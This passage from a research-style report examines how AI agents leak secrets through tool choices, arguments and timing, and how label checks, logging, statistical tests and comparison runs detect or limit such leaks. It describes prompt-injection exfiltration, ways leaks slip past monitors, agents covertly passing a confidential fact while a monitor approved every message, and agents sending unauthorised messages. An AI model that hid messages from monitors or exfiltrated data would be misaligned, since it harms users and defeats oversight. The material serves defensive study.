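The 2011 paper extended the method to systems that answer requests from several clients, and let the predictions depend on any public information. For an agent, that could include the name of the tool, if the observer is allowed to know it, so that a file lookup doesn't have to wait as long as a web search. *Language-based control and mitigation of timing channels* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2012) combined timing control with information-flow control in a programming language. Programs that the language accepts provably leak only a bounded amount of information through timing.

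Cock, Ge and colleagues write that a well-designed operating-system kernel can provably eliminate storage channels, which leak information through stored data, but that timing channels are "still beyond the reach of formal analysis". They therefore tested defences against timing leaks on seL4, a formally verified kernel, and collected 2,000 hours of observations. One defence released server responses at fixed times. An agent's delays also depend on a language model and on distant servers, so a schedule for an agent would need similar testing.

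### What protection costs

Fetching extra pages and spacing out calls make an agent slower, but it can still finish the task. Label checks can stop it from finishing.

Costa and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | Fides with label checks |
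|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 |
| Chat | 93 | 20 | 48 |

On average across the four areas, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, and Fides completed 50%. The checks stopped every real attack in the benchmark, while 152 succeeded against the unprotected agent. The benchmark measures whether an agent carried out planted instructions, but not what an outsider could infer from its choices. A perfect score therefore doesn't conflict with the small effect that Fides had in the tests by Liang and colleagues.

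Part of the loss came from mistakes with variables by GPT-4o, which is now an old model. With o1, a stronger model at the time, Fides completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same checks. But a better model can't complete tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent when the file is untrusted.

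Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL completes half as many banking tasks when its policy checks are switched on. An agent written in their own language completed about as many as CaMeL did without the checks, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. So a proof need not reduce usefulness further, at least on these tasks. Dongol warns against judging a design by security alone, because a monitor that refuses every call would also meet his standard. For example, revoking an agent's ability to send messages as soon as it reads untrusted text prevents injected messages, but also stops the agent from replying to an email.

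Human approval can recover some of the lost tasks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier comparisons were unfair to label checks, because an unprotected agent in serious use would need a person to approve its important actions, whereas one with labels has to ask only when a call breaks a rule. They told the agent about the labels and rules so it could plan around them. It completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides without any approvals, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

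Approval helps less when the choice of action itself reveals the secret, because the action can look reasonable. For example, a visit to a diabetes page looks like a sensible step towards finding a clinic.

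## What monitoring can and cannot detect

A person asked to approve one visit to a diabetes page has little evidence for judging whether it leaks a secret. Monitoring software can gather more evidence by comparing thousands of runs or repeating a task with a different hospital letter. But it can compare only recorded data, and most of the differences it finds have nothing to do with a secret.

### What to record

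The software that runs an agent's tool calls can save each call's name, arguments, destination and time. A network monitor can record traffic that bypasses this software, and the developer may be able to save the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

| Record | What it can help detect | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | Unusual choices, numbers or orders of calls | The options the agent passed over |
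| Arguments | Copied, reworded or encoded secrets, and the choice of link | What a phrase implies to its recipient |
| Destinations | Calls to unfamiliar services | What a permitted service does with the data |
| Times | Unusual pauses and rhythms | Delays added after a call leaves |
| Network traffic | Requests missing from the tool log, and message sizes | The text of encrypted messages |
| Written reasoning | Stated plans to communicate | Leaks that the agent doesn't intend or mention |

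A record of the call alone is often not enough to detect a covert channel. If a log shows that the clinic assistant opened the third link on a page, an investigator also needs a copy of the page, to see the other links, and a list of the private material the agent had already read. The log's timestamps also need to be precise. One of the timing channels described below adds at most 20 milliseconds to each gap, which a log kept in whole seconds can't show.

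Network records can reveal routes that nobody thought to log. The ChatGPT weakness that Check Point found let data leave through a background service, so a log of ordinary tool calls might not have included it. Written reasoning is most useful when agents plan openly, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, but an assistant that opens the diabetes page because it looks relevant may never write that the visit reveals anything. A full log also contains a copy of every secret that passed through it, so the defender has to protect the log.

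### The MITRE ATLAS entry

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a US non-profit research organisation's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, added the entry "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" (AML.T0086) in September 2025. The entry describes an attacker who gets an agent to send sensitive information, through a tool's inputs, to an inbox, document or server that the attacker controls. The 2026 edition rates the technique "Realized", its label for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents.

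MITRE recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs, its intermediate steps and decisions, the data it accesses, the tools it uses, any installation commands and the agent's identity. It also recommends least-privilege permissions. An agent gets only the access its task requires, an agent that acts for one user gets no more access than that user has, and a shared tool takes on the restrictions of whichever agent calls it.

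The MITRE entry also recommends requiring human approval, separating the agent's components, checking inputs and outputs with software outside the agent, and limiting tool use once untrusted data has entered the context. Elsewhere in the catalogue, MITRE describes how planted instructions can get around such limits by telling the agent to wait for the user's next request, when a limit that lasts only one turn will have expired.

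AML.T0086 covers only information placed in the inputs of tools that can write, such as those that send mail or edit documents. The clinic assistant leaks through a tool meant for reading, so a defender who monitored only writing tools would miss the leak. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes the same technique in D3FEND, a companion catalogue of defences. The page does not yet link the technique to any digital artifacts, which are the files or traffic that a defence might examine.

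### Looking for the secret in the arguments

A content check searches outgoing arguments for private material. A simple version compares the text with a list of known secrets, and a more elaborate one uses a language model to judge whether the text reveals anything private.

Searching tool arguments for secrets works best when the secrets have an unusual, fixed form. MITRE suggests that testers plant synthetic secrets, or "canary records", where an agent might read them, and then try to extract them. No legitimate task needs a canary, so finding one in an argument is strong evidence of a leak. A leak of the word "diabetes" is much harder to detect because the word appears in many legitimate queries.

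Huang and colleagues and *Silent Egress* found that rewording or splitting a secret weakens the check. A monitor that examines the whole session can do better, but it has to recognise which pieces belong together.

Checking the meaning of each message does not guarantee detection either. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents learned to pass on a confidential fact with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance, even though a monitor approved every final message.

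Searching the text of requests misses some leaks. If the directory numbers its pages, the address of the diabetes page contains no medical term. When the assistant reveals something by not opening a page, there is no request to search.

### Comparing timing with ordinary traffic

Statistical checks ignore the content and look for unusual patterns. Network researchers developed many of them long before AI agents existed. In *IP Covert Timing Channels* (2004), Cabuk, Brodley and Shields built a timing channel between two US universities and tried to detect it. Their program sent or withheld packets at regular intervals, so the gaps between packets clustered around a few lengths.

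Two tests used stretches of 2,000 packets. A regularity test measured whether the gaps between packets varied by the same amount throughout. A similarity test sorted the gaps by length and counted how many neighbours in the sorted list were nearly equal. In the covert traffic, about 40% of neighbours differed by less than 0.5%, compared with 8% to 11% in ordinary web, file-transfer and remote-login traffic.

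Both tests caught the plain channel every time. Cabuk and colleagues then tried to disguise it. When the sender switched between three interval lengths, the regularity test failed, but the similarity test still caught every covert flow at seven of its eight settings. When the sender replaced half of the covert intervals with intervals from ordinary traffic, which halved its speed, the similarity test missed 87% to 100% of the flows.

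The similarity test's false-alarm rate was 10% at seven settings and 30% at the eighth, which was not the setting that had missed covert flows. But Cabuk and colleagues tested only ten ordinary flows of each type, so a 10% rate means one flow was wrongly flagged, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Gianvecchio and Wang (2007) compared four tests on three channels in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*. The first channel was simple and resembled the one from 2004. The second replayed gaps from real traffic in a new order, and the third slightly delayed a person's keystrokes. Gianvecchio and Wang set each test to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary samples. The table shows how often each test caught each channel.

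| Test | Simple channel | Replayed gaps | Delayed keystrokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference from the normal distribution (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Regularity | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The entropy test sorts gaps into 65,536 narrow ranges, chosen so that ordinary traffic fills them evenly, so it can detect many small shifts that together change the distribution. The delayed keystrokes produced such shifts, although the average gap rose only from 1.264 to 1.274 seconds. The conditional entropy test uses five broad ranges and measures how much each gap depends on the ones before it. Replaying real gaps in a new order preserves their lengths but breaks this dependence.

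No single test caught all three channels, but the two entropy tests together did. However, these channels were not designed to defeat the entropy tests. Cabuk's dissertation, *Network covert channels*, likewise concludes that traffic analysis can counter traditional timing channels that have no added disguise. Berk, Giani and Cybenko (2005) instead proposed measuring how close a source comes to the channel's capacity. This works against a deliberate sender who wants speed, but it could miss a patient sender or an accidental leak.

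The conditional entropy test could in principle also be applied to tool names, to check whether each call follows the earlier ones in the usual way. But these tests need data from many runs, and an agent can leak a diagnosis in a single run. At twenty calls per run, collecting 2,000 calls takes 100 runs. Gianvecchio and Wang used training sets of ten million packets to learn what ordinary traffic looked like, and collecting the same number of tool calls would take half a million runs.

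### Cachin's bound

In a 1998 model of steganography, the practice of concealing messages in innocent-looking material, Christian Cachin gave a limit that applies to every detector that compares normal behaviour with message-carrying behaviour. Let P(x) be the probability of seeing behaviour x in a normal run, and Q(x) its probability in a run that carries a message. The relative entropy measures how different the two are:

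D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

It is zero only if every behaviour is equally likely in both cases. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on a fraction a of normal runs and a fraction d of message-carrying runs. Then

a log₂(a/d) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − d)] ≤ D(P‖Q).

The left side is the relative entropy between the detector's yes-or-no outputs in the two cases. Processing the behaviour can't make the two cases easier to tell apart. As D(P‖Q) approaches zero, d must approach a. The detector then raises alarms equally often in both cases, which is no better than guessing.

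Suppose the clinic assistant normally opens the general list on half its visits, and a signalling assistant opens it on 60%. The relative entropy between the two patterns is about 0.029 bits per visit. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector using one visit can catch at most about 4.5% of signalling visits. Relative entropy adds up over independent visits. Catching a signalling assistant 90% of the time with 1% false alarms requires 3.21 bits, so without more information, any detector needs at least 109 visits.

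A channel can carry information even when the relative entropy is zero. Suppose the assistant normally picks each of four equally good clinics a quarter of the time. If it instead used its choice of clinic to encode which of four equally common diagnoses the patient had, it would still pick each clinic a quarter of the time. A log of the clinics would look normal, but a receiver who knew the code would learn 2 bits from each choice.

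A defender who also knows each user's diagnosis could detect this channel, because the same diagnosis would always go with the same clinic. Cachin's bound still applies, but P and Q are now distributions over pairs of diagnoses and clinics, and they differ greatly. Recording what the agent read can therefore expose a channel that is invisible in the record of its actions.

### Whether an agent has normal behaviour

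The calculation assumed that the defender knew how often the assistant normally opens the general list. For a general-purpose agent, the normal rate of an action depends on the task. A research agent may visit about a hundred websites to answer one question, while an agent checking a calendar might visit none.

Even ordinary web traffic varied too much for the older tests to work. In one comparison, Gianvecchio and Wang found that its regularity scores averaged 12.6 with a standard deviation of 23.0, so an ordinary sample could look as regular as a covert one.

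A defender can set a separate baseline for each kind of task, but the benefit is limited because, in the runs Li and colleagues recorded, tasks of the same kind were only slightly more alike than tasks of different kinds. Dividing tasks more finely also leaves fewer runs in each group for estimating what is normal.

The baseline may also include the leak. If an assistant always opens the page that matches its user's condition, a test for unusual behaviour won't flag it, because that is the assistant's normal behaviour. A baseline taken from OpenAI's package service in mid-July 2026 would have included tens of thousands of unauthorised messages and files.

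Normal behaviour is easiest to define for an agent with a fixed routine, such as one that processes every invoice with the same five tools in the same order. Any departure from the routine stands out. But such an agent also has few choices through which to signal, so checking for departures works best where tool choice and order could leak little information anyway.

### Watching several channels together

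A monitor that examines only arguments or only timing may miss a message carried in the other. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) tracks message text, metadata, tool calls, timing and actions on the environment together. The paper mainly proposes a filter that admits a message only if it satisfies strict rules, but it also compares weaker controls, including logging alone.

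Tailor tested whether a decoder could recover a secret from agents' messages. It measured the decoder's advantage, which is how much more often the decoder was right than the best guess made without seeing the messages. With no controls, the advantage was 31.5 percentage points. Logging the messages for later audit did not change this. Rewording the messages reduced the advantage to 24.1 points, cleaning them up reduced it to 18.1, and forcing them into a fixed format reduced it to zero for the decoder tested.

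The result for logging is unsurprising, because a log doesn't alter or stop anything. Tailor doesn't report how many leaks an auditor would later have found, so the experiment doesn't give a detection rate. Finding a leak later can still help when the owner can replace the secret, which is possible with a password but not with a diagnosis.

In further tests with open models, the decoder's advantage was about 35 percentage points for planning and negotiation but only about 2 for summarising. Tailor attributes the difference to the number of acceptable options. Several plans may satisfy the same request, and the choice among them can carry information. An average over all tasks can therefore hide the ones that leak most. The models were small, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the figures may not hold for stronger agents. Tailor also treats replacing a model as a security change that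 calls for new tests, since a new model may use tools differently.

### Repeating the task with a different secret

In a comparison run, the defender tests for noninterference by changing or masking part of the input and checking whether the agent's actions change. For the clinic assistant, the obvious test is to swap the diabetes letter for one about asthma and keep everything else the same.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects prompt injection by comparing the model's normal run with masked runs. At each step, the model proposes its next tool calls in the normal run. It also proposes calls in a masked run, where the context contains everything the tools have returned so far but a neutral prompt replaces the user's request. Calls that serve the user's request should be absent from the masked run, while calls ordered by a planted instruction should remain. MELON raises an alarm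 if a call in the normal run closely matches one from the masked runs.

MELON flags calls that stay the same when the user's task is removed. A leak test must instead flag calls that change when the secret changes. MELON would probably miss the ordinary clinic leak, because the assistant visits the directory only when the user asks it to.

Zhu and colleagues first tried removing the user's task, but the model sometimes took the earlier tool results as a pattern to copy and made arbitrary calls. These could happen to match a legitimate call and cause a false alarm, or differ from the malicious one and cause a miss. Comparing the runs step by step could also miss a match because the agent might finish the user's task before obeying the planted instruction in a normal run, but obey at once in the masked run, where it had no task to finish.

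MELON reduces these problems by adding the neutral prompt and some worked examples, and by comparing each call with all the calls from earlier masked runs. It compares only tool calls, because the accompanying text can differ even when the calls are the same. On AgentDojo, which Costa and colleagues also used, MELON with an added defensive prompt reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 0.32%. The agent still completed 68.7% of its users' tasks while under attack.

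In a leak test, arbitrary or shifted calls would mostly cause false alarms, because they make two runs differ for reasons unrelated to the secret. Ordinary randomness has the same effect. If the clinic assistant opens the diabetes page in 60% of runs with the diabetes letter and 40% of runs with the asthma letter, two runs with different letters will differ on whether they open that page 52% of the time. Two runs with the same letter will differ 48% of the time, so a single pair of runs provides almost no evidence of a leak.

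A tester would need about 180 runs with each letter to detect that difference 90% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the difference, as Tailor also notes, so a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20 would take about 740 runs with each letter. A small test can therefore easily miss a real leak, but a handful of runs is enough if the assistant always opens the page with one letter and never with the other.

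Always using the model's most likely output would reduce the randomness but could mislead the tester. The two letters may also differ in length, tone or the hospital's name, any of which might change the next call. Using several letters for each diagnosis would help separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of the wording.

MELON doesn't carry out the calls proposed in its masked run, so the test adds nothing to a website's log. A leak test could work the same way, but it would examine each choice along the path the agent has already taken. After the assistant has opened the diabetes page, its text stays in the context, so swapping the letter may no longer affect the next call. Repeating the whole task avoids this problem but requires copies of the websites, because otherwise the test itself will send revealing requests to outsiders.

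The tester must also know which data is secret and have a believable replacement for it. Even then, a change in the agent's actions may be legitimate. For example, the user may want a clinic to have a diagnosis. Repeating the test hundreds of times is practical for a common task before release, but hardly for every request an agent receives.

### Ten leaks in 100,000 runs

A good monitor can still produce mostly false alarms if leaks are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 10 leak a secret. A monitor that catches 90% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless runs would flag about 9 leaks and 1,000 harmless runs.

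| | Runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | About 1,009 |

Only 9 of about 1,009 alerts, or 0.9%, are real. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes 168 hours, or more than four working weeks. The reviewer may also struggle to recognise the real ones, since a visit to a clinic directory that leaks information can look like any other visit.

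The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 for half the alerts to be real. Gianvecchio and Wang ran each test on 100 ordinary samples, far too few to establish a rate that low.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether the 1% rate applies to runs or to calls. If a monitor checks each of twenty calls separately and has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, it will flag about 18% of harmless runs, or roughly 18,000 out of 100,000.

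A second test can help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would leave about 8 real alerts and 10 false ones. But an unusual, harmless task may trigger both tests, so the improvement could be much smaller. A comparison run would be a sensible second test for suspicious timing because it uses different evidence.

Random audits avoid the false-alarm problem but need many samples. If a fraction f of records are bad and an auditor checks m records independently, Tailor gives the chance of finding at least one bad record as 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With 10 leaks in 100,000 runs, an auditor needs about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, even if they recognise every leak they check.

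A larger share of alerts is real when leaks are common, as accidental ones may be. If one run in ten leaked, the same monitor would raise 9,000 real alerts and 900 false ones, so about 91% of alerts would be real. Reviewing them one by one would then make little sense. The company would do better to change the agent or its tools, then measure the leak rate again on a sample of runs.
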